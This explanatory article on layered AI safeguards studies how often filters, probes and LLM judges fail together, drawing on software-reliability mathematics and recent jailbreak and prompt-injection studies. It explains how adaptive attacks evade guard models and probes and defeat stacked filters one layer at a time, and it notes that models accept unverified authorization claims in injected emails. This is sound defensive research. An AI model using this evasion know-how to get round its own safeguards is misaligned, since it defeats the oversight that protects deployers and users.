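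Putting that policy in the system prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, and newer models are not always more reliable. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it can't verify, such as an email that says "your manager has already approved this." A rule layer that checks for the approval in the shop's own records is not affected by how convincing the email is.

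## How much does a second layer add when both can fail for the same reason?

A second layer is useful whenever it catches an attack the first one missed. How often that happens depends heavily on whether the two tend to miss the same attacks. Engineers worked out most of the mathematics in the 1980s to learn whether programs written by separate teams would fail together, and it applies to safeguards with few changes.

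### Two filters that each miss one attack in ten

Suppose the online shop checks incoming emails with two filters, and each filter misses 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first filter misses 100. If the filters err independently, the second misses 10% of those 100, so 10 attacks get past both and the joint miss rate is 1%. If the second filter misses the same 100 attacks, it adds nothing and the joint miss rate stays at 10%.

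Most real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. For two layers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ that examine the same inputs, the joint miss rate is exactly

$$P_{\text{joint}} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 when they miss independently, positive when they tend to miss the same attacks, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. Each $s$ is the standard deviation of a layer's results when a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, so a layer with miss rate $p$ has $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds regardless of how the layers work.

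For the shop's two filters, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both 0.3, so the joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times $\rho$. A correlation of 0.43 gives 4.9%, nearly five times the 1% the shop would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. That correlation is realistic, since *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports it as the median for pairs of LLM judges under its stricter definition of a miss.

The second filter is still worth having at 4.9%, because it stops about half of the attacks that the first one missed. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* argues that correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer but doesn't remove it, as long as that layer blocks some attacks that the first one misses. Multiplying the miss rates would therefore overstate the protection, but correlation alone is a poor reason to drop a layer.

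The formula assumes that both layers judge the same input, but real systems often run them in sequence, and the first may rewrite the prompt before the second receives it. Correlations are also hard to compare between pairs with different miss rates. If one filter misses 10% of attacks and another misses 50%, their correlation can't exceed 0.33, even if the weaker filter misses everything the stronger one does. A correlation of 0.33 would mean total overlap for that pair but only partial overlap for the shop's.

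### Some attacks are hard for every filter

Two layers can fail together without sharing a supplier, training data or anything else. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this for computer programs in a NASA memo, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In their model, the difficulty of an input is the proportion of programmers whose software would get it wrong. For safeguards, the difficulty of an attack is the chance that a filter built for the job would miss it.

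Suppose nine tenths of the attacks on the shop are crude and one tenth are well disguised. Each filter misses 2% of the crude attacks and 82% of the disguised ones, which comes to 10% overall. The filters have different makers and no common code or data, and within each group of attacks they err independently. Both filters then miss 0.04% of the crude attacks (0.02 squared) and about 67% of the disguised ones (0.82 squared). The joint miss rate is

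$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.82^2 = 0.0676$$

or 6.8%, with no shared defect anywhere. The correlation is 0.64.

This happens because a miss is informative. When the first filter misses an attack, there is an 82% chance that the attack is one of the disguised ones, so the second filter will probably miss it too. In general, if $\theta$ is the difficulty of a randomly chosen attack, two filters with the same difficulties have a joint miss rate of

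$$P_{\text{joint}} = (\text{mean of } \theta)^2 + \text{variance of } \theta$$

The first term is the product of the two layers' miss rates. The variance can't be negative, so in this model the product never overestimates the joint miss rate, and it is correct only if every attack is equally hard to catch. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty was unlikely in most applications.

When failures are rare, even a little variation in difficulty across inputs can make extra programs much less useful. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which programs failed on about two inputs in 10,000 on average, and almost all inputs caused no failures at all. If the programs had failed independently, a majority vote among five would have cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. In their model, the vote cut it by a factor of about 100. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs,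 compared with five under independence.

If two of a provider's layers miss the same attacks in a test, that doesn't show that common ownership caused the failure. An outside company's filter might have missed those attacks too, because they were hard. To find out, a tester would have to compare pairs of layers from one company with pairs from different companies on the same attacks.

### Layers that find different attacks hard

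Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write with deliberately different methods. What one method makes difficult, another may make easy. Their formula replaces the variance with a covariance, which measures whether the two methods struggle with the same inputs:

$$P_{\text{joint}} = (\text{mean of } \theta_A)(\text{mean of } \theta_B) + \text{covariance of } \theta_A \text{ and } \theta_B$$

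A covariance can be negative, so two layers can do better than independence. Suppose the shop replaces its second filter with a check against its order records. The check also misses 82% of one tenth of attacks and 2% of the rest, but its hard tenth consists of attacks on orders with incomplete records, and none of these are well disguised. Now four fifths of attacks are easy for both layers, and each remaining attack is hard for only one. The joint miss rate is

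$$0.8 \times 0.02^2 + 0.2 \times 0.82 \times 0.02 = 0.0036$$

or 0.36%, about a third of the rate under independence. The correlation is only about −0.07, so a slightly negative correlation can be very valuable when misses are fairly rare.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in their review *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. But they thought it reasonable to believe that different methods always produce somewhat different difficulties. If so, a pair of layers built with different methods should be more reliable on average than a pair built with the same method, provided the individual layers are equally reliable.

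The layers may not be equally reliable, though, and then the shop has to weigh the second filter's miss rate against how much its failures overlap with the first's. In the running example, adding a filter with the same hard tenth as the first gives a joint miss rate of 6.8%. Adding an unrelated filter that misses half of the crude attacks and half of the disguised ones gives 5%. The unrelated filter would be the worse choice only if it missed more than about 68% of attacks. A deployer that compares only the filters' individual miss rates could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

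### Measuring what a pair of layers is worth

Nuclear engineers usually handle shared failures with a simpler tool, the beta factor. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen say the nuclear industry led the development of such methods, and they date the first guideline to a 1975 reactor safety study. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines beta ($\beta$) as the share of a component's failures that engineers attribute to a common cause; the rest are random.

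Suppose a plant has two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands, and $\beta$ is 10%. Common causes then disable both pumps about once in 10,000 demands. Independent failures would disable both less than once in a million, so the common causes account for nearly all the risk. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* therefore neglects independent double failures altogether. That shortcut would not suit the shop's filters, which miss so many attacks that independent double misses matter too. With the same $\beta$ of 10%, the joint miss rate would be roughly

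$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.01 + 0.0081 = 0.018$$

or 1.8%. To reproduce the 6.8% of the two similar filters, $\beta$ would have to be about two thirds.

The beta factor assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group. This fits a faulty update that switches off all of a provider's filters at once. With $\beta$ at 10%, the shop could add a hundred more filters of the same kind and the joint miss rate would never fall below 1%. When the shared cause is a hard attack, each added filter still has a chance to catch it. A third filter that finds the same tenth of attacks hard would lower the joint miss rate from 6.8% to 5.5%, and a fourth would lower it to 4.5%.

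Running the second filter at another company protects the shop from the first company's faulty updates, but it doesn't help with disguised emails if both filters read the same text and miss the same disguises. To catch those emails, the shop needs a layer that works differently or uses different information.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* proposes a measure that is easier to interpret, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

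$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate $g$, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. The shop's two similar filters are equivalent to ln 0.0676 divided by ln 0.1, or about 1.17, independent layers.

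| How the second layer relates to the first (each misses 10%) | Correlation | Joint miss rate | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses exactly the same attacks | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Finds the same tenth hard | 0.64 | 6.8% | 1.17 |
| Is moderately correlated | 0.43 | 4.9% | 1.31 |
| Errs independently | 0 | 1% | 2 |
| Finds a different tenth hard | −0.07 | 0.36% | 2.44 |

The measure can mislead when the layers differ in quality. If one filter misses 10% of attacks and the other misses those same attacks plus others, for 50% in all, the second filter adds nothing, but the pair still scores 1.54. The paper therefore reports the lowest possible score, or floor, next to each result. The score also measures only how independent the filters are, so two independent filters that each miss half of all attacks score a perfect 2 even though together they let a quarter of attacks through.

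### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of the independence assumption concerned N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Advocates hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

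Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a separate program that had passed several million tests.

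The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 cases with multiple failures. The actual count was 100 standard deviations from that prediction, too far for chance to explain.

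Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which it could do by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. That angle is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry, not the specification. Versions from the two universities also failed together, so placing the teams 3,000 miles apart did not prevent joint failures.

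Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment tested a casual classroom process rather than the disciplined one they recommended. They argued that the program was too small to allow much diversity, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the programmers lacked a strict protocol for communication. They also cited a six-version UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare.

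In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiment had counted identical faults but never tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are quite different. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Their own versions also had lower published failure rates than those in the critics' experiments. The strongest part of the reply was a replication by a NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group had examined 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

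Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether failures were independent. The wider question of how far a better process could reduce shared failures stayed open for longer. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called fault correlation debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), and Lyu had been one of Knight and Leveson's critics.

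Using three versions greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment, though by much less than independence would have, and people overstate the result when they cite it as proof that N-version programming fails. An average single version failed on about 70 cases in 100,000, while a majority vote among three versions failed on about four. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one case in a million. Littlewood and colleagues found that systems with several versions were more reliable on average in every controlled experiment they knew of, sometimes much more so. But individual systems varied a lot, and some of Knight and Leveson's three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

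Aircraft makers disagreed about whether the benefits of separating software teams outweighed the drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in the A320. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important way to catch errors in the requirements. AI providers face a similar choice with safeguards. A provider that designs all its layers together can fix the gaps between them, but may also build the same misunderstanding into each one.

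Researchers have recently repeated the experiment with AI systems as programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) gave coding agents the same missile-interceptor specification and found that combining versions still improved reliability on average. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested whether failures were independent across twelve language models and 224 programming problems. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, two such studies in 2026 found substantial shared failure among coding agents.

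### False refusals add up

An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it, but a harmless request fails if any layer blocks it. Misses therefore multiply, at least when layers err independently, while false refusals accumulate. If seven independent layers each block 1% of harmless requests, the share that they block together is

$$1 - 0.99^7 = 0.068$$

or 6.8%. A shop with 2,000 conversations a month would turn away about 136 honest customers instead of 20.

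Correlation between layers reduces the share of harmless customers who are blocked. If all seven layers blocked the same customers, the total would stay at 1%. Harmless requests probably vary in difficulty, as attacks do. A message saying that a kettle "nearly killed me" might trigger several filters at once, so the real total may be below 6.8%.

Stacked safeguards can also refuse far more harmless prompts than their separate measurements suggest. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes a stack of seven safeguards, several of them set to block 1% of ordinary instructions. On harmless prompts from safety benchmarks, combining the separate measurements gave a false-refusal rate of 60%, but the assembled stack refused 83%. One likely reason is that some layers changed the prompt before others checked it. Safeguards set to block 1% of one set of harmless prompts also didn't keep that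 rate on another set.

Whether a second filter is worth its false refusals depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, so the shop receives two a month. If the filters err independently, adding the second prevents one successful attack about every five and a half months. If the same tenth of attacks is hard for both to detect, it prevents one about every 15 months. Either way, it may block about 20 more honest customers a month, or roughly 110 for each attack prevented in the independent case and 310 in the other. That could be acceptable if an attack empties the shop's bank account, but probably not if it costs a £40 refund. Holding a flagged request for staff to check would do less harm than refusing it.

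Another option is to block a request only when at least two of three layers flag it. The table assumes that each layer misses 10% of attacks, that the same tenth of attacks is hard for all three, and that their false refusals are independent.

| Rule for blocking | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 10% | 1% |
| Any of three layers objects | 5.5% | 3.0% |
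| At least two of three object | 9.3% | 0.03% |

Voting nearly eliminates false refusals but gives up most of the extra protection, because at least two of the three layers usually miss a disguised attack. Adding more filters to the vote wouldn't fix this. Eckhardt and Lee showed that when most versions fail on some inputs, adding versions to a majority vote makes it more likely to fail on those inputs. With enough filters voting, the shop would catch almost every crude attack but miss almost every disguised one, so its miss rate would again be 10%.

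### An attacker can choose the hard cases

All of these calculations depend on the mix of attacks. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. That is reasonable for reactor software, whose inputs aren't chosen to make it fail, but not for safeguards facing an adaptive attacker, who searches for inputs they handle badly.

Suppose scammers discover that disguised emails work better and start to send more of them. The shop's two filters stay exactly as they were, but the numbers change:

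| Share of attacks that are disguised | Each filter misses | Correlation | Both filters miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.64 | 6.8% |
| 50% | 42% | 0.66 | 34% |
| 100% | 82% | 0 | 67% |

In the last row, every attack is now equally hard to catch, so the filters are independent. Two thirds of attacks still get through because each filter's miss rate has risen to 82%. The shop could not have predicted this 67% by putting its original miss rates and correlation into the formula, because the attackers have changed all three numbers.

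The shop would do much better with the filter and the order-record check, which are weak against different attacks. Scammers who sent only disguised emails would get past both layers 1.6% of the time, and so would scammers who targeted only orders with incomplete records. Scammers would do best to look for a new kind of attack that both layers are weak against. The original test can't show whether one exists, because the people who supplied its attacks weren't looking for one.

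More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. That result applies only to demands drawn from the same mix as the test. A shop could run 4,600 recorded attacks through its filters without one succeeding and still lose money to a scammer who tries something that isn't in the recordings.

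Even a single layer's miss rate can change a lot with the attacker's method. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that one classifier let through 3% of attacks by one automated method and 19% by another that had a thirtieth of the search budget. The paper therefore treats an attacker's success against the full stack as a separate quantity that can't be predicted from the layers' individual miss rates or their correlation. Measuring it requires letting attackers target the whole system and repeating the test when their methods change.

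## Do safeguards built around one model miss the same attacks?

Safeguards built around the same language model often fail on the same attacks, but nobody has shown that sharing the model is the cause. Much of the overlap seems to arise because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard is in place.

### The argument from shared training methods

Developers make most models safe in much the same way, which is one reason to expect shared failures. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examine seven AI safety techniques and seven conditions in which each might fail. In one condition, a model learns to behave well in training and badly elsewhere. In another, models become so capable so quickly that their supervisors can no longer judge their work.

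Three of the techniques are cheap to add to current models: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise the training of a stronger one. By Dung and Mai's count, training on people's ratings can fail in five of the seven conditions. The other two techniques can fail in the same five and also if AI systems collude. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the process all three build on, in which a developer trains a model on a huge amount of text and adjusts its behavior afterwards. Techniques that abandon this process share fewer weaknesses with these three, but they cost more or produce less capable models, so companies have little reason to adopt them.

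This is a good reason to suspect shared failures, but Dung and Mai did not measure them. They assessed each technique by reasoning about it, and they call the analysis exploratory. Their text and table sometimes disagree. In the text, they warn that iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for AI systems, may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as prone to neither. Even a fully accurate table would show only that two techniques can fail under the same condition, and they might still rarely fail together. The analysis covers ways of training a model but not the filters that a provider or deployer puts around one.

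### Seven safeguards and two attacks

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed measured deployed safeguards directly. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small open model from 2023, and tried to make it comply with 100 harmful requests. They used two automated attacks that took the defense into account. One tried a median of 720 prompts per request, and the other tried only 24. Each attack ran three times against each safeguard, so every percentage below covers 300 attempts.

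| Safeguard | How it works | Success of the large attack (720 prompts) | Success of the small attack (24 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | A separate classifier with 8 billion parameters checks the prompt and the reply | 3% | 19% |
| Cautionary prompt | Extra instructions make the model readier to refuse | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation vote | The model answers several slightly altered copies of the prompt, and the majority decides | 65% | 19% |
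| Middle-layer probe | A linear probe reads activations from the middle of the network | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | A linear probe reads activations from an early layer | 75% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds very improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks text with unusual tokens, without using a model | 74% | 24% |

Only the guard model gave strong protection against the large attack. The perturbation vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. But the small attack did almost as well against the guard model as with no safeguard, although the comparison is rough because each safeguard faced a separate search. The cautionary prompt, one of the five that made no measurable difference against the large attack, gave the most protection against the small one. A deployer who had tested only with the large attack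 would probably have kept the guard model, dropped the cautionary prompt and ended up with little protection against the small attack.

The guard model is also the only one of the seven with its own language model. Its result against the large attack fits the idea that a separate model helps, but it may just have been the best detector, and its separate model helped little against the small attack.

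### The same behavior, the same prompt and the whole stack

Suppose a scammer wants a refund for a kettle nobody bought. One email gets the request past the shop's first filter, and a differently worded email gets it past the second. Both filters are vulnerable to the same fraud, but there may be no single email that gets past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore ask separately whether attackers can get the same behaviors past each safeguard, whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, and what gets through when all the safeguards run together.

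They recorded which of the 100 behaviors the large attack unlocked behind each safeguard and calculated the correlation for every pair of safeguards. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the fifteen pairs without the guard model. These correlations don't by themselves show a shared weakness, because the attack produced similar ones with no safeguards in place. When they ran it three times against Vicuna alone and compared the runs with each other, the average correlation was 0.62, because the attack unlocked many of the same behaviors each time.

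No pair of safeguards was distinguishable from this control. The highest pair was 0.026 above it, while the control's three estimates spanned 0.094. When Alotaibi and Ahmed replaced the automatic grades on the doubtful replies with a human reader's, none of the fifteen pairs was above the control.

They then adjusted for how easily the attack had unlocked each behavior from the unprotected model. The average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained about 71% of the original correlation. The share was 83% under a second statistical method. Eckhardt and Lee predicted this pattern for software. But the share was 48% with the small attack, and 34% when Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama 2, another small open model from 2023 that refuses much more readily.

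The comparison with the control was unlikely to reveal a shared blind spot. Five of the six safeguards in those fifteen pairs had no measurable effect on the large attack, so attacking two of them was much like attacking the unprotected model twice.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same 800 prompts, all produced by the large attack, through every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1, meaning that they failed on exactly the same prompts, because neither blocked any of them. Each therefore also had a correlation of 1 with the unprotected model. A tester who left out the unprotected model could easily mistake two filters that block nothing for two filters with the same blind spot.

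A high block rate can also overstate how much protection a safeguard adds. With Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but the model would have refused nearly all of them anyway. The token-anomaly check blocked only 295 but added more protection, because it stopped prompts that would have worked.

The large attack succeeded 2.3% of the time when all seven safeguards ran together around Vicuna and 3.0% of the time against the guard model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The six extra layers therefore added no measurable security against this attack, but they raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 26% to 83%. Ordinary customers would probably get fewer refusals, because these prompts came from a benchmark that pairs each harmful request with a harmless counterpart.

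Based on separate tests of the safeguards, the expected refusal rate was only 60%. It would have been 81% if the safeguards had refused prompts independently, so they were refusing many of the same ones, which should have limited total refusals. But the assembled stack refused another 23 of the 100 prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own, because the cautionary prompt and the perturbation vote both change what the model receives. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused all but two.

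Testing the safeguards separately also made the stack look safer than it was. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone and the 47% predicted from the separate tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to the way the safeguards interact, but chance probably explains much of it. An attack sometimes fails by chance, and a prediction built from separate tests counts every such failure as a block, so it can show protection even when neither safeguard provides any. Two runs against the unprotected model, each with a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67% of behaviors. The predictions for three of the four pairs were between 65% and 67%.

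### A good detector that blocked no attacks

The middle-layer probe did very well until the attack targeted it. Its AUROC on the original harmful and harmless requests was 0.93, which means it would score a random harmful request above a random harmless one 93% of the time. At the threshold Alotaibi and Ahmed had set, it blocked 89 of the 100 original harmful requests. But it blocked none of the 300 prompts that the large attack produced against it, because the attack had pushed every score into the range the probe gives to harmless text.

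The early-layer probe was better at telling two collections of harmless text apart (AUROC 0.87) than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (AUROC 0.64), so it had probably learned to recognize topics more than harm.

Anthropic's probes may be harder to evade, since human attackers found no universal jailbreak for the system that contains one. But a probe's score on unmodified prompts is very weak evidence of how well it will detect attacks designed to evade it.

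### Is the shared model to blame?

Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the shared model to explain the correlations. All seven safeguards protect the same network, so an input that misleads the network might also mislead a probe that reads its activations. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't require it. After controlling for difficulty, the remaining correlation is small and could come from how the benchmark's prompts were written or from the language model that graded the replies.

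A direct test would change the underlying model and keep the safeguards the same. Repeating the experiment on Llama 2 was inconclusive because the large attack succeeded against that model only about 15% of the time, even without safeguards. With so few successes, the three control correlations (0.50, 0.24 and 0.17) were too far apart to serve as a baseline. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* found similar correlations between LLM judges and couldn't identify the cause either.

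The causal evidence is better for models themselves. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models and found that strong jailbreaks transferred more reliably between models that represent text in similar ways. When the researchers trained one model to be more like another, jailbreaks for the first worked better on the second, so similarity between models can cause shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models from the same developer agree more often when both are wrong. Neither paper tested safeguards, but their results give a provider some reason to worry if it builds its product and its LLM judge from the same base model.

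Vicuna and Llama 2 are also old and small, which limits what Alotaibi and Ahmed's results can show about current products. Each model has about 7 billion parameters, and leading providers now sell far more capable models with stronger safeguards. The experiment covered only single-prompt jailbreaks, so it doesn't apply to the injected emails that threaten the shop's refund agent.

Testing a newer model the same way would be difficult, because testers can measure the correlation between safeguards only if the safeguards fail fairly often. Anthropic's testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in its probe system, which is too few to calculate a useful correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed consider measuring correlation between effective safeguards an open problem.

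### Three cloud platforms around the same model

The closest comparison of commercial products is an older, simpler study, Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* It compared the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms, all placed around the same language model and set to their strictest levels. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. The team finished testing before March 10, 2025, using 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked before. With no filters, the model refused 109 of the jailbreak prompts and answered the other 14.

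| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts the input filter blocked | 65 (53%) | 112 (91%) | 114 (92%) |
| Harmless prompts the input filter blocked | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |
| Harmful answers with only the input filter on | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answers with only the output filter on | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Platform 2 blocked almost as many attacks as Platform 3 with far fewer false refusals, so a filter can be strict without refusing as many harmless requests as Platform 3 did.

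In this test, the model and the input filters didn't noticeably tend to miss the same prompts, though these figures allow only a rough check. The model on its own answered about 11% of the jailbreak prompts. If its failures were independent of those of Platform 1's input filter, it should have answered about six of the 51 prompts that the filter missed, and it answered five. On the other two platforms, the same assumption gives about one expected harmful answer each, and there were none.

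The counts are very small, though, and Platform 1's 65 blocked and 51 missed prompts add up to 116 instead of 123. The prompts also came from a public benchmark and were not adapted to the filters.

Role-play prompts made up most of the misses on every platform: 42 of 51 on Platform 1, 10 of 11 on Platform 2 and 7 of 9 on Platform 3. The three filters might share a blind spot, or most of the 123 prompts might have used role-play, which would produce this pattern even if the filters had nothing in common. Unit 42 gives an example of a prompt that got past all three input filters, but calculating a joint miss rate would require a count of such prompts.

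### What happens when attackers adapt

Attackers can adapt their prompts to a defense, and published defenses do much worse when they do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defenses against attacks tuned to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defenses found attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one model trained to resist prompt injection, 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of the adaptive ones.

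Four of the 12 were separate detectors, including Google's Model Armor and one from Protect AI, an outside vendor. The attacks got past both of these more than 90% of the time, so having a different owner made little difference in this test. The most resistant of the four still let through 71% of attacks. The attackers received the detectors' confidence scores as feedback, an advantage many real attackers lack.

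Nasr and colleagues mainly attacked one defense at a time, but they report that combining several detectors didn't fix the problem. They still call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defense because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks cheaply. Many scammers who write to a small shop are probably unsophisticated.

Guard models can also look better than they are because their developers train them on public attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guard models and found that they performed up to 57 percentage points worse on new attacks than on public benchmarks, though the gap for one model was only 6.5 points. A deployer who compares two filters by benchmark score could easily pick the one that performs worse on new attacks.

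In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested what an adaptive attacker can do to a whole pipeline. They placed an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Both filters ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2, rather than on Qwen. They set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless prompts, which is stricter than would be practical for most products. None of the ordinary attacks succeeded on a set of clearly dangerous requests.

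An attack designed for layered defenses succeeded on 71% of the same requests. A version prepared on a stand-in pipeline, without access to the real one, succeeded on 33%. The filters still gave some protection, since an ordinary attack on the unprotected model succeeded more often than either of these attacks. But running the filters on a different company's model was not enough to secure the pipeline. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked a prompt can work on the layers one at a time, so it matters less whether they share a weakness.

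McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, so that attackers can't tell which layer stopped them. They also advise developers to keep safeguard models private and not to offer them, or closely related versions, as open models or separate moderation services. Providers are well placed to follow this advice, but a company that relies on a free open filter can't keep it private, so attackers can download the same filter and test attacks on it.

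McKenzie and colleagues also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, by attacking their components separately. But the version of the attack prepared on a stand-in would not have worked against classifiers that, like Anthropic's, check a reply while the model is still writing it.

A judge that runs on the same kind of model as the product might be especially easy to defeat. In *Same Model, Different Hat*, McCauley and Schulz (2025) found that one attack could fool both a model and the LLM judges in OpenAI's Guardrails library. They work for HiddenLayer, which sells competing protection. *SoK* (2025), a study of jailbreak guardrails, is somewhat reassuring because prompt injections in its tests did not make guardrails built on language models abandon their task. But those guardrails were only modestly good at catching the injections.

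The safeguard that held up best against an adaptive attacker did not rely on the protected model's judgment. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations in more than 20,000 attacks, using an automated attacker that kept changing its approach as it tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in the application's own code, which examined each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This check had an easier task than a general content filter, presumably because its developers knew exactly which secrets to look for. The shop's refund cap has a similarly narrow task.

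## Does a safeguard from another company fail independently?

A safeguard from another company does not necessarily fail independently. In the most direct test so far, LLM judges from different companies missed many of the same dangerous actions. A layer of text rules and an LLM judge failed together much less often, so using a different mechanism seems to matter more than using a different company.

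A filter run by another company still protects a deployer from one provider's faulty updates and stolen passwords, as long as the filter doesn't run on that provider's model. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns against treating separate organisations as proof of separate errors. Under IEEE 1012, an engineering standard the paper discusses, a checker is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

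### Text rules and LLM judges on the same actions

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (October 2026), Chenglin Yang compared how five safeguards handled 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a cloud setting. A safeguard should have blocked 560 of them and allowed 379. The other 180 called only for a warning, and Yang left them out of the error counts. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the safeguards, so the results don't cover an adaptive attacker.

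One safeguard was a rule layer with 174 text patterns. The other four were LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each safeguard could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. A review stops an action only if somebody is there to do it, so Yang treated reviews as catches in a lenient count and as misses in a strict one.

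The table gives two of the pairs under the lenient count.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges failed together nearly five times as often as independent layers would, while the rules and the judge failed together at about the rate expected of independent layers.

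Under the strict count, any two judges counted as about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the rules plus one judge counted as about 1.9 to 2.1. Using all four judges together raised the count only to 1.65. The rules plus one judge let through 7 to 14 of the 560 dangerous actions, depending on the judge, while all four judges without the rules let through 19.

### When a judge asks a human

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, while no other judge sent more than 17. If those reviews count as catches, its miss rate was 1.4%, by far the best of the four judges. If they count as misses because no one reviews the actions, the rate was 9.8%, which was ordinary for the group.

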